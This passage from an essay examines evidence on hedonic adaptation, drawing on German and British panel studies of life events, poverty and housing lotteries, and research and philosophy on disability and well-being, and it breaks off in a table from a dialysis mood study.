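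Adaptation is also useful, according to an Association for Psychological Science article on a 2007 review by the psychologist Richard Lucas. It protects people from prolonged emotional states that could harm them and helps them let go of goals that have proved unrealistic.

### Following the same people for years

Brickman's accident victims had to recall how happy they had been before the accident. In a panel study, interviewers question the same people every year, so researchers have ratings from both before and after an event. Interviewers for the German Socio-Economic Panel have asked people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 every year since 1984. Clark and colleagues used the first 20 years of West German data, which included more than 130,000 yearly answers from people aged 16 to 60. They raised the age limit to 80 to study widowhood.

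They estimated an equation of this form for each event:

satisfaction this year = personal constant + controls + effect for the time since the event + chance variation

The personal constant, which statisticians call a fixed effect, differs between people but stays the same every year. Cheerful people are more likely to marry and unhappy people are more likely to become unemployed, so simply comparing the unemployed with everyone else would confuse the effect of unemployment with the kind of person who becomes unemployed. With a constant for each person, the equation compares people with themselves in other years.

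The controls include age, health, income, education and number of children. The remaining terms measure the event's effect by the time since it happened, with one term for people in the first year, another for those in the second, and so on, up to a single term for five years or more. If people do not adapt, all these terms should be about equal. If they adapt completely, the later ones should be close to zero.

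The degree of adaptation can then be put as one number:

degree of adaptation = 1 − (late effect ÷ early effect)

Suppose a woman usually rates her life 7.5, but rates it 6.5 in the first year after being widowed and 7.3 in the fourth. The early effect is −1.0 and the late effect is −0.2, so she has adapted by 80%. Zero percent would mean no adaptation, and more than 100% would mean her rating had risen above its old level.

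The table applies this formula to Clark and colleagues' estimates, using the effect in the fourth year (three to four years after the event) as the late effect.

| Event | First year | Fourth year | Five years or more | Adaptation by the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage, men | +0.31 | +0.07 | −0.08 | 77% |
| Marriage, women | +0.39 | −0.05 | −0.16 | 112% |
| Widowhood, men | −1.02 | −0.09 | +0.31 | 91% |
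| Widowhood, women | −1.02 | +0.10 | +0.32 | 110% |
| Unemployment, men | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.52 | 13% |
| Unemployment, women | −0.53 | −0.49 | −0.15 | 6% |

Widowhood has the largest initial effect of any event studied, a drop of about one point in satisfaction, and most of it is gone after two years. Marriage raises satisfaction by less, and the gain fades about as fast. Men who are still out of work in the fourth year are nearly as dissatisfied as in the first.

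The percentages are less exact than they look. Only 57 answers came from men in their fourth year as widowers, and the margin of error around their estimate of −0.09 runs from about −0.48 to +0.29. Clark and colleagues conclude that they cannot reject complete adaptation, but a lasting loss of almost half a point is still possible for these men. The apparent recovery of women after five years of unemployment is based on 33 answers.

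The unemployment effects in the table are measured against being outside the labor force, for instance as a student or homemaker. Men with jobs were 0.23 points above that level, so a man in his first year of unemployment was about one point lower than he would have been with a job. The gap for women was about half a point.

The unemployment figures describe only people who stayed unemployed. Clark and colleagues left out those who found work because a recovery caused by the new job would look like adaptation. Of 1,087 men who became unemployed after losing or leaving work, few were still without a job three years later. The personal constants allow for the possibility that gloomier people take longer to find work, but not for the possibility that those who take longest also adapt more slowly.

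When the equation accounted for whether men currently had a job, being laid off lowered their satisfaction by 0.25 points in the first year, 0.20 in the second and almost nothing after that. So the lasting harm seems to come more from being out of work than from the memory of being dismissed. However, Lucas's review found that people who had been unemployed did not fully recover even after getting a new job.

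### Which baseline

Clark and colleagues report complete adaptation to divorce, but Lucas reports that divorced people do not, on average, return to their earlier level of happiness. Both used the German panel. They disagree partly about which earlier period to use for comparison.

People usually become unhappy well before they divorce. Men's satisfaction was 0.25 points below the comparison level three to four years before a divorce and 0.49 points below it in the last year before. In the first year afterwards it was only 0.07 points below, and after five or more years it was 0.56 points above. Divorce will therefore look like a relief if researchers compare satisfaction afterwards with the last years of the marriage, but it may look like a lasting loss if they compare it with the years before the trouble started.

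The formula for the degree of adaptation gives no useful result here because it divides by the early effect, which is almost zero. For men it gives about 900%, which is meaningless. The formula works only for events that have most of their effect when they happen.

Findings also depend on the method used. Clark, Diener and colleagues concluded in a 2006 version of the same paper that adaptation to marriage was incomplete, but in the version published in 2008 they could not rule out complete adaptation. Using British data, Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald found that people who divorced ended up better off than before. Lucas's review gives an average recovery time of about seven years after bereavement, much longer than the two or three in the table. The evidence that people mostly recover from losing a spouse is stronger than the evidence on how long they take.

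After the birth of a child, women's satisfaction was 0.18 points above baseline in the first year and 0.20 points below it by the third. Five years or more after the birth, it was close to baseline. Clark and colleagues count this as full adaptation, but fading pleasure alone would not explain the drop below baseline. Parents of a two-year-old are probably responding to new circumstances, such as broken sleep and disagreements about sharing childcare.

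All of these figures are averages, and an average can return to zero when few individuals do. If half the widows in a sample end up 0.5 points above their old level and the rest 0.5 points below, the average will look like complete adaptation. Lucas, Clark and colleagues found such differences after changes in marital status when they followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*. On average, people moved back toward their baseline, but those who had reacted most strongly at first were often still far from it years later.

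### Judgments last longer than feelings

In the largest synthesis of this research, *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) combined 188 publications with 65,911 participants, covering four family events and four work events. Most events affected people's evaluations of their lives more strongly and consistently than their feelings. Buecker (2023) also describes the effects on evaluations as longer-lasting.

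The panels measure life satisfaction, which is a judgment and can differ from how people feel day to day. A man who has been unemployed for four years may rate his life 6 instead of 7 because he thinks a man of his age should have a job, yet be in a reasonable mood most days. If so, his feelings have adapted, but his satisfaction score doesn't show it. A hedonist would be less worried about him than the table suggests. On a desire theory, the score is closer to what counts, provided it reflects that he still wants to work.

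Studies with adequate samples find the same pattern for lottery wealth. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference had not shrunk after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Brickman and colleagues had surveyed 22 winners and asked only about happiness, on which money seems to have the weakest effect.

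By the 2010s few researchers still defended the strong set-point theory. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* describes how the field moved from believing that people can adapt to anything to believing that most people's happiness is stable but can change permanently. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a summary by Ed Diener and colleagues, who reported that people adapted completely to marriage but not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years.

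Luhmann and colleagues concluded that how desirable an event is supposed to be does not explain the differences in how people adapt. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* summarizes one meta-analysis as finding sustained declines after divorce, unemployment and the loss of a spouse, but only temporary increases after marriage and childbirth. However, the Swedish winners kept their gain, and in the German panel most of the harm from widowhood passed.

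A better guide may be whether the circumstances keep drawing the person's attention. Someone without a job has an empty morning every weekday, and friends who ask how the search is going. Such reminders would make it hard to think about other things or adjust to a new standard. The idea is plausible but untested, and marriage is a difficult case for it, because people tend to adapt to marriage even though they see their spouse every day.

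### Poverty

Poverty is a condition of this kind, and the one in which Sen and others most feared that people would learn to be content with little. If they are right, people's satisfaction should drop when they become poor, then recover while their incomes stay low.

Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, examined whether life satisfaction recovers while people remain poor, using data on almost 54,000 people in Germany from 1985 to 2012. Satisfaction fell when people became poor, and it fell further the deeper their poverty was. It showed little sign of recovering during a spell of poverty, and no particular cause of becoming poor explained this lack of adaptation.

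For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, in brothels or on the street. The interviewees' overall satisfaction with life was slightly below neutral and lower than that of better-off comparison groups, but their satisfaction with particular parts of their lives was positive on average. Biswas-Diener and Diener concluded that the interviewees were more satisfied than one might expect, perhaps because of strong relationships with family and friends.

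The two findings are compatible because the researchers measured changes within each person in Germany, but satisfaction at only one time in Calcutta. A slum dweller who is satisfied with her family may have adapted to her circumstances, or she may simply have a good family. Researchers cannot tell which without an earlier rating. Whether she is "more satisfied than one might expect" also depends on what the observer expected.

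The groups also differ in ways that could affect adaptation. Most Germans who become poor remember having more money and live among people who still have it, whereas many people in a Calcutta slum have been poor all their lives and have mostly poor neighbors. The German result is therefore good evidence against the idea that people who fall into poverty soon stop minding it. It is much weaker evidence about people who were born poor and never formed a higher standard, the group Sen mainly had in mind.

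### New houses in three countries

In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) tested whether very poor people get used to an improvement in their lives. They studied 2,373 households in a program that built small prefabricated houses for families in informal settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. There were more families than houses, so a lottery decided who got one. The researchers could therefore use the families who missed out to estimate how satisfied the others would have been without a new house.

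After about 16 months, the share of people satisfied with their quality of life was roughly 20 percentage points higher among families with a new house than among those without. After about 24 months, the gap had shrunk by 60%, to roughly 8 points. Using a model of adaptation, Galiani and colleagues estimated that the effect was shrinking by 20% a month and forecast that it would disappear by month 28. They had presented the result in a 2015 column, *The half-life of happiness*, as evidence that even the extremely poor take material improvements for granted.

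The gain at 16 months is well supported because the lottery makes the two groups comparable, but the fading is less certain. The lottery decided who got a house but not how long each family had lived in it before the interview, and families who got their houses early may have differed from those who got them later. Some satisfaction answers were also missing and were replaced with estimates. When the three countries are analyzed separately, the result is statistically significant only in Mexico.

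The title's comparison with radioactive decay can also be checked with arithmetic. A substance with a constant half-life loses the same fraction of what remains in every equal period. If satisfaction behaved like this, the gain would shrink to 40% of its size every eight months, which is a half-life of about six months. Working backward from month 16, we divide by 0.4 for each eight-month step:

| Months in the house | Gain in percentage points, if the half-life were constant |
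|---|---|
| 24 | 8 |
| 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 50 |
| 0 | 125 |

The share of satisfied people can rise by at most 100 percentage points, so a gain of 125 points is impossible. The model's rate of 20% a month implies an even larger gain at month zero, of more than 700 points. So the gain cannot have faded at a constant rate from the start.

The gain may have faded slowly at first and faster later. If it fell by the same number of points every month, it would have started at 44 points and reached zero at about month 29, close to the forecast. Or it may have held steady for a year while families were still fixing up the house, and then dropped. Part of the fall between months 16 and 24 may also have been a difference between families who had moved earlier and those who had moved later, rather than fading. Two points in time are too few to choose between these possibilities, and a weak basis for predicting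 the gain at month 28.

Even if the gain in satisfaction did vanish, there could be several explanations. The families may have started comparing their homes with better ones, or stopped noticing the dry floor. Some may have begun to use the answer scale differently. The houses may also have deteriorated, in which case the families would be right to be less pleased with them.

Only the last of these explanations gives any reason to think that the house had stopped being worth having. A person who gets her first pair of glasses is delighted for a week. Two years later she hardly thinks about them, and her satisfaction with life is probably what it was before, but she can still read the bus numbers and would be upset to lose the glasses. Similarly, a child in one of the new houses still sleeps sheltered from the rain in month 30, as in month 3. On an objective list theory that includes shelter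 and health, the full benefit remains.

A desire theorist would ask whether the family still wants the house. We could find out by offering to swap it back for their old home, but not by asking them to rate their life as a whole. The women in Andhra Pradesh whom Nussbaum met would not have chosen to return to life without clean water, even though we would not expect them to be thrilled every time they turned on a tap.

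The fading is most troubling for hedonists, because on their view a house that no longer affects how people feel no longer benefits them. But before concluding this, they would need to know how people felt from day to day. A yearly question about quality of life can miss a night without leaks or a morning without a cough, especially once the family sees both as normal.

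## How people with disabilities rate their lives

In most surveys, most people with serious disabilities are not unhappy, though they tend to be less satisfied than other people. This suggests that people can adapt even to things they keep noticing. A family can stop noticing a new house, but someone with a serious disability has to deal with the disability whenever she gets out of bed or crosses a road.

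### Interviews and a survey answered by blinking

Writers on the disability paradox usually cite Albrecht and Devlieger's *The disability paradox* (1999), which reports interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger concluded that quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with other people, for both satisfied and dissatisfied interviewees.

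If that is right, the good ratings reflect something valuable in people's lives and not just low standards. But interviews at a single time cannot show whether feeling balanced and getting on with family came before enjoying life or after it. A man who enjoys life may find it easier to get on with his family and be more inclined to describe himself as balanced.

The sample is a bigger problem. The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* describes what seems to be the same study as covering 11 social networks of disabled people. Someone with no social network would have had little chance of an interview, which matters because relationships are a large part of Albrecht and Devlieger's explanation. Even with a random sample of 153, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, so the true share could be less than half. The interviews are good evidence that many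 people with serious disabilities think well of their lives, but they can't show how common this is or how the same people would have rated their lives without a disability.

Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, is a more extreme case. The person is fully conscious but cannot speak or move their arms and legs, and typically communicates by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patient association to fill in a questionnaire with a helper. Ninety-one replied (54%), and 65 answered enough questions for the analysis.

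Respondents rated their well-being from −5, the worst period of their life, to +5, the best period before they became ill. Forty-seven people, or 72%, gave a rating of 0 or higher, which Bruno and colleagues counted as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18 people.

Of the 168 people invited, 47 were counted as happy. The true share of happy members could range from 28%, if everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, to 89%, if everyone missing was happy. Neither extreme is likely, but 72% is probably too high. People who returned the questionnaire without completing these questions were in more pain and had less education than those in the analysis. Respondents also depended on helpers to record their answers, and a man whose wife is reading his eye movements may not want to tell her that he is miserable.

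Happier respondents had usually been locked in for longer. Bruno and colleagues could not tell whether these respondents had adapted over the years or whether unhappy patients had died sooner. Also, 55% of respondents had regained some speech and 70% had regained some limb movement.

Only about half of the happy respondents wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, compared with 14% of the unhappy ones. Bruno and colleagues admit that this makes the happy ratings harder to interpret. But a person who enjoys her present life could still not want resuscitation because she fears surviving with further brain damage. Four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia said they wanted it.

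Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues surveyed 39 patients with locked-in syndrome twice, six years apart (*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, 2015). According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life the second time, and the degree of physical handicap at the start was unrelated to quality of life at the end. However, a sample of 39 would probably not reveal a correlation weaker than about 0.3, and the second survey could not include patients who had died.

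People who rate their lives highly can also have problems that somebody could fix. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients said they were in pain, and most of them had not told clinical staff. A doctor who assumed that a contented patient had no problems would miss this pain.

### A good life can still involve a loss

The claim that disabled people usually have good lives is easy to confuse with the claim that disability does not lower well-being. If a woman's life satisfaction falls from 8 to 6.5 out of 10 after she loses her sight, she still has a good life, but her disability has lowered her well-being.

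*Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) used a British national panel in which people rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. People without a disability averaged 5.28. Among people whose disability prevented them from working, the average was 4.69 for those who could do everyday activities such as housework and climbing stairs, and 4.05 for those who were unable to do at least one of them. Even the most disabled group's average was just above the midpoint of 4, but more than a point below the average for people without disabilities.

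Hiller shows how the claim that disabled people's lives are usually good gets confused with the claim that disability causes little or no lasting loss of happiness. In 2007, the legal scholars Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger wrote that a "massive body of research" had found little or no permanent loss of enjoyment among people who become disabled. They argued that courts should therefore not compensate accident victims for lost happiness. One of the three papers they cited, published by Thomas Mehnert and colleagues in 1990, reported a large American survey in which more than two-thirds of disabled people were satisfied with their lives. But disabled people in that survey were also more than four times as likely as other people to be dissatisfied. The survey supports the first claim but counts against the second, which Bagenstos and Schlanger needed for their argument.

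A comparison at one time cannot settle the second claim, because people who are poor or already in bad health are more likely to become disabled. As with unemployment, researchers need ratings from before the change.

### Before and after the onset of disability

Richard Lucas published the first large study of this kind in 2007. He followed 679 people in the German panel who became disabled, for an average of about seven years before onset and seven years after. He also followed 272 people in the British panel for shorter periods. Life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings are spread. If it were 2 points on a scale of 0 to 10, these falls would be between 0.8 and 2.5 points.)

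Lost income and work explained only a small part of the fall. Hiller reports that after Lucas adjusted for both, the Germans were still half a standard deviation below their baseline and showed no sign of adaptation.

Oswald and Powdthavee used the British panel and reached a different conclusion. They estimated an equation that can be simplified as follows:

satisfaction = a × disabled now + b × share of the last three years disabled + c × (disabled now × share of the last three years disabled) + other influences

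For someone who has just become disabled, the share is 0 and the effect is a. For someone who is disabled now and was disabled throughout the last three years, the share is 1 and the effect is a + b + c. These are the early and late effects used to calculate the degree of adaptation.

Oswald and Powdthavee estimated the equation twice, once with fixed effects, which compare people only with themselves, and once with random effects, which also use differences between people. The table shows the estimated changes on the 1-to-7 scale.

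| Estimate and severity | Newly disabled | Also disabled for the last three years | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects, moderate | −0.41 | −0.20 | 52% |
| Fixed effects, severe | −0.60 | −0.41 | 32% |
| Random effects, moderate | −0.63 | −0.77 | None |
| Random effects, severe | −0.96 | −1.06 | None |

The often-cited estimate that people adapt to disability by 30% to 50% comes from the fixed-effects rows. But when Oswald and Powdthavee used only people who had stayed in the panel throughout, their estimate of adaptation to severe disability rose to more than 60%, and they could not rule out complete adaptation to moderate disability.

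Sixty-one people rated their satisfaction before and after they became disabled. Their average rating was about 4.8 in the two years before onset, 3.7 in the year of onset and 4.1 two years later, so they had regained a little over a third of the satisfaction they had lost.

### Why the panels disagree

The plot helps explain why the two methods give such different answers. People who later became disabled rated their lives about 4.8 before that, already half a point below the average for people without a disability. Comparing different people can hide a recovery, because some of this earlier gap may be counted as an effect of years of disability. Comparing each person with their own earlier ratings avoids this problem.

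Oswald and Powdthavee think Lucas's method was closer to random effects, but say they can't be certain this explains the disagreement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Lucas also measured how far people's ratings fell below their own earlier ones.

Results also depend on who is studied. *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2011) used the same German panel as Lucas but included only men aged 21 to 58, and found that their satisfaction eventually returned to its earlier level. In a follow-up, Pagán-Rodríguez (2012) again found no statistically significant difference between men's satisfaction five years after onset and three years before it.

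Hiller gives two reasons to discount this result. About 63% of the men in the follow-up counted as disabled because they had reported poor health two years in a row, not because they had an official certificate. Pagán-Rodríguez also kept men in the sample if they stopped being disabled after the first year. This may have happened often. *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being* (Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier British finding that only a small proportion of working-age people who become disabled stay disabled long term.

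Suppose that 100 men become disabled and each loses one point of satisfaction. Five years later, 60 are no longer disabled and have returned to their old level of satisfaction, while the other 40 are still disabled and still one point down. The average loss is now 0.4 points, which looks like 60% adaptation even though nobody has adapted to being disabled. According to Hiller, Jones and colleagues' Australian data show a sharp drop in satisfaction when disability began that did not reverse during the study.

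Age may make a difference too. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) points out that many of the people in Lucas's panels became disabled in old age. Their disability may have been one step in a decline that brought new losses each year and ended in death. *The Effect of Disability Onset Across the Adult Life Span*, also based on the German panel, found that people who became disabled between 40 and 64 were more likely to adapt. People with milder disabilities and more active social lives were also more likely to maintain their satisfaction.

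But older people's life satisfaction can also recover after disability. de Hond, Bakx and Versteegh (2018), in *Can time heal all wounds?*, studied 5,341 people in a European survey, with an average age of 72. All had a chronic illness and developed lasting trouble with everyday tasks such as shopping, cooking or managing money. Their life satisfaction fell at first and then rose. According to the model, someone with two such limitations would return to about their old level of satisfaction after five and a half years. These estimates describe people who survived and kept answering the survey, and difficulty with shopping is milder than many of the disabilities in the other panels.

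The same people became more satisfied with their lives, but their ratings of their own health did not recover at all. Unlike the Indians with undiagnosed high blood pressure, they remained aware of their condition. They may have found other sources of satisfaction, lowered their standards for a good life, or begun to use the satisfaction scale differently.

Panel studies consistently show that satisfaction falls when people become disabled, and the evidence suggests that it usually recovers in part. Estimates of full recovery come mainly from samples that include people with mild limitations or people who got better. Studies that follow people with lasting, severe disabilities generally find that a substantial loss remains.

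### Hiller's review

There is no meta-analysis of how disability in general affects life satisfaction. For his 2023 review, Hiller searched two large databases and discussed every study he found since 2000 that compared disabled and nondisabled people in Western countries. He concluded that disabled people have lower well-being on average, that the difference lasts, and that discrimination and poor accommodation probably do not account for all of it. He also concluded that disabled people in wealthy countries typically have good lives, and that the difference is smaller for some disabilities present from birth.

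Hiller looked separately at 20 studies of particular conditions. By his count, 14 were evidence against the idea that disability makes no difference to well-being, four supported it and two were unclear. The 14 covered conditions including spinal cord injury, migraine, Parkinson's disease and blindness.

One of the four supporting studies, a review that found a good overall quality of life among people with schizophrenia, seems to have been included by mistake. The finding is evidence that they live well, but without a comparison it cannot rule out that schizophrenia has made their lives worse. The other three were studies of adults with cerebral palsy or spina bifida, both present from birth.

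Hiller's review is limited because he did not pool the results statistically and the studies defined disability and well-being in different ways. He reports that Elizabeth Barnes, whose view of disability he criticizes, is more skeptical than he is that the studies converge. In *How Disability Affects Well-being*, a 2025 summary on the Blog of the APA, he stands by his conclusions but doubts whether it is worth asking about disability as a whole instead of one condition at a time.

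People with more severe disabilities tend to be less satisfied with their lives, which is one reason for that doubt. In Mehnert's survey, 86% of people with slight disabilities were satisfied, compared with 80% of those with moderate, 61% with somewhat severe and 49% with very severe disabilities. The review quoted in Bet On It's *Bumps on the Treadmill* reports that Germans with a certified disability of 100% were 1.20 standard deviations below their baseline. Hiller notes that people with mild disabilities in the same panel had lost very little.

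How much of the body a disability affects is a poorer guide to life satisfaction. According to Replication Index, people paralyzed in all four limbs are about as satisfied as those paralyzed only in the legs, and having enough money and feeling healthy are better predictors. People who rate their disability as severe may be thinking of pain, exhaustion and the activities they have had to give up, as well as the movements they can't make.

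An Australian study also found large differences among disabled people. Griffith University's *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (2024) followed more than 3,700 people with disabilities from 2011 to 2021. About 33% had consistently high scores, 19% started lower and improved, 12% declined and 36.5% had consistently low scores. People with psychosocial disabilities, such as mental health conditions, were the most likely to be in the low group. People with higher incomes and more education were more likely to be in the high group.

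The researchers concluded from these results that the disability paradox mostly does not hold up over time, but the results don't support so strong a conclusion. They used a health score rather than a measure of life satisfaction, so a woman in constant pain would score low even if she loved her life. And the paradox is a gap between what disabled people report and what outsiders expect, which can exist even if people with milder disabilities do better than people with severe ones.

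### Disabilities from birth

Adults disabled since birth often rate their lives higher than those who became disabled later. In a 1992 survey that Hiller cites, people with congenital disabilities had an average life satisfaction of 5.30, compared with 4.97 for people with acquired ones. Some studies find no difference in life satisfaction between adults with spina bifida or cerebral palsy and the general population.

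Kathleen Bogart studied people with mobility disabilities in 2014 and also found higher satisfaction among those who had been disabled since birth. Replication Index reports that the length of time people had been disabled did not matter in the same way. People who had lived with an acquired disability for decades were still less satisfied than those disabled since birth. Replication Index treats this as evidence against adaptation, which should increase with time.

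That inference works only if adaptation is slow. The British plot might suggest that people regain part of their lost satisfaction in the first few years and then level off. If so, a person 30 years after an accident would be no more satisfied than a person ten years after one, and both would be less satisfied than someone who had never had one.

Replication Index offers a more persuasive explanation of the gap. People who grow up with a disability form their idea of a good life around what they can do. Someone who becomes disabled at 40 has to revise plans, friendships and habits that depend on her old abilities. Bogart found that a positive identity as a disabled person accounted statistically for at least part of the link between early onset and satisfaction.

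People disabled from birth have adaptive preferences in a broad sense, because they formed their wants with certain options closed to them. But everyone grows up with some options closed, and nothing in these surveys suggests that disabled people's wants are worse as a result.

Despite the good results for adults, children with spina bifida or cerebral palsy often report lower well-being than other children, partly because of pain and poor sleep. Half of the people with spina bifida in one long-term study had died by age 28 or 29, so surveys of adults miss many of those with the most serious complications. Congenital disabilities are a small share of all disabilities, so the evidence on acquired disability is more relevant to most disabled people.

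### Is disability a mere difference?

Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* that physical disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it makes a person's body unusual but does not by itself make her worse off. On the rival view, which Barnes calls the bad-difference view, disability would be bad for people even if society fully accommodated them. Barnes accepts that prejudice and inaccessible buildings make many disabled people's lives worse, and that a disability can be good, bad or neutral for a particular person, depending on her other circumstances.

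One argument for this view, as Hiller reconstructs it, is that everyone lacks countless abilities, such as flying or seeing ultraviolet light, and we don't think their lives are worse for it. A deaf person lacks one more, the argument goes, but like everyone else she has other abilities to build a life with. Hiller is not persuaded, because people compare themselves with others and adapt imperfectly to what they feel they are missing, as a man who has gone deaf might miss music.

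Those who believe disabled people can live as well as others can reply that the main goods in life come in many forms, so a person who can no longer enjoy symphonies may find as much beauty in painting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objection that someone who can enjoy both sunsets and symphonies still has one if the other becomes unavailable, while someone who can enjoy only symphonies depends more on effort and luck. On this argument, a disabled person can live as well as anyone else but has less protection if things go wrong.

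Jeff McMahan argues that if each disability were neutral, having all of them should be neutral too, which nobody believes. But losing a route to friendship or beauty may do little harm when ten others remain and great harm when it is the last. McMahan's argument therefore shows that enough disabilities together are bad, but not that any single one is.

Another objection is that if disability is neutral, making someone disabled would seem no worse than curing a disability. Barnes answers that causing a disability without consent interferes with a person's life, takes a risk with it and imposes the burden of adjusting to a new way of living. The panels give some idea of that burden and suggest that for many people it lasts well beyond a year or two.

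Hiller's main objection is about what "by itself" means. A dedicated runner who loses the use of her legs will probably be worse off, even in a society with perfect wheelchair access. Someone who never cared about running would lose less, so we could attribute the harm to the runner's preferences rather than to the disability. But people who become disabled as adults already have preferences, and the evidence suggests that these are hard to change. Hiller concludes that if we set preferences aside when describing disability's effects, we learn little about the people we are trying to describe.

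This objection is strong against the claim that acquired disability is usually harmless, but Barnes's claim is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think disability is bad in itself in every case, and few, if any, think its overall effects would typically be neutral even in a society without prejudice. Many writers on both sides accept the intermediate view that disability makes some lives worse, makes some better and leaves others about the same. That view is compatible with Hiller's evidence of an average loss.

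Averages can also hide what matters most to a person making a choice. An example in the encyclopedia compares two lifesaving operations with roughly the same average harm. The first leaves every patient with slightly stiff limbs. The second does no harm to 98% of patients but leaves the other 2% with total paralysis and severe chronic pain. Many people would care a great deal which one they had.

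### How much of the loss comes from social barriers

Whether the bad-difference view is right depends partly on how much of the loss would remain in a fairer society. Eric Emerson and colleagues tried to estimate how much of it is due to social conditions. Hiller reports that in a 2012 study of Australians aged 15 to 29, differences in background, hardship, and economic and social resources accounted for 74% of the gap in low psychological health between disabled and nondisabled people, and 54% of the gap on a general mental health score. In a British study from 2020, social factors accounted for 73% of the gap in personal well-being.

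The method doesn't show that about three-quarters of the loss comes from social barriers, because an analysis that adjusts for employment or social contact also counts some effects of poor health as social. Some disabled people are unemployed because employers discriminate, and others because they are too ill or exhausted to work. Hiller says his chronic migraines sometimes kept him away from social events that nobody could have rearranged to suit him.

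The method can also miss social causes. If a survey records income but not broken elevators or rude doctors, the effects of these omitted factors will remain in the unexplained quarter. Better medical care might relieve pain and poor sleep, even though they look like direct effects of a condition. Hiller also accepts that a society that prizes physical independence may teach people preferences that make disability harder to bear if they become disabled.

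Comparisons between countries avoid some of these problems. Cretien van Campen and Marc van Santvoort found a gap in well-being between disabled and nondisabled people in all 21 European countries they studied in 2013. Even in Finland, where disabled people did best, the gap was about half a standard deviation. It was smaller in wealthier countries with stronger social support, which suggests that policy makes a difference. Low vitality explained more of the gap than work or social contacts did, but the sample included people whose illness hampered their daily activities, so low energy was to be expected.

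*Factors associated with life satisfaction of Korean older adults with disabilities* (2026) found that among older disabled people living alone, those with jobs, less financial hardship, more contact with people close to them and enough help with daily tasks were more satisfied with their lives. People who accepted their disability were also more satisfied. Because the study measured everything at one time, acceptance may have made people more satisfied, or a tolerable life may have made the disability easier to accept.

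No study can observe a society without any prejudice against disabled people, and philosophers disagree about what such a society would have to provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the more modest question of how disabled people would fare in a society that gave them the minimum that any plausible theory of justice requires. Researchers could make some progress on this by following the same people before and after a reform. If one region made its buses accessible five years before another, researchers could learn more about barriers by comparing disabled residents' satisfaction in the two regions than by adjusting for income again.

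## Why outsiders expect disability to be worse than patients report

Becoming disabled usually lowers a person's satisfaction with life, but outsiders tend to expect a much bigger loss than patients report. *Decision-making strategies* gives two examples on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. People on kidney dialysis rated their quality of life 0.56, while healthy people put it at 0.39. People with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, rated theirs 0.92, while people without one guessed 0.80.

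Outsiders may be bad at affective forecasting, or predicting how they would feel in circumstances they are not in. Patients may also make their lives sound better than they are, perhaps to reassure their families or to avoid seeming like complainers. Researchers cannot tell which is happening from the two groups' ratings alone, so they need to know how patients feel from hour to hour.

### What physicians expect

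*Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 714 practicing US physicians in seven specialties, with a response rate of 61%. Although doctors meet disabled people at work and might be expected to know better than most outsiders, 82.4% said the overall quality of life of people with significant disability was "a little worse" or "a lot worse" than that of people without disability.

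The 82.4% figure doesn't prove that the doctors were wrong. It combines the answers "a little worse" and "a lot worse", and the question covered every kind of significant disability at once. A doctor who chose "a little worse" could be right, since the panel studies also show lower average satisfaction among disabled people. But even a doctor with a fair view of the average may misjudge an individual patient.

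The physicians' answers about their own practice are more worrying. Only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as other patients, and 56.5% strongly agreed that they welcomed disabled patients. Iezzoni and colleagues did not collect data on treatment decisions, so we don't know whether doctors who expect disabled patients to have a poor quality of life offer them less treatment.

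### A week of moods

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, measured the moment-to-moment mood of 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, race and sex. Most of the patients spent about three hours on a blood-filtering machine three times a week, and they had to limit what they ate and drank.

Patients and healthy people carried a handheld computer for seven days. It beeped at random moments, once in each 90-minute period of the day for most people. Each time, they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients answered 39 times on average and healthy people 43 times. At the end of the week, both groups estimated their moods in several real and imaginary situations.

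| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Same week, as recalled | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Typical week, as estimated | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

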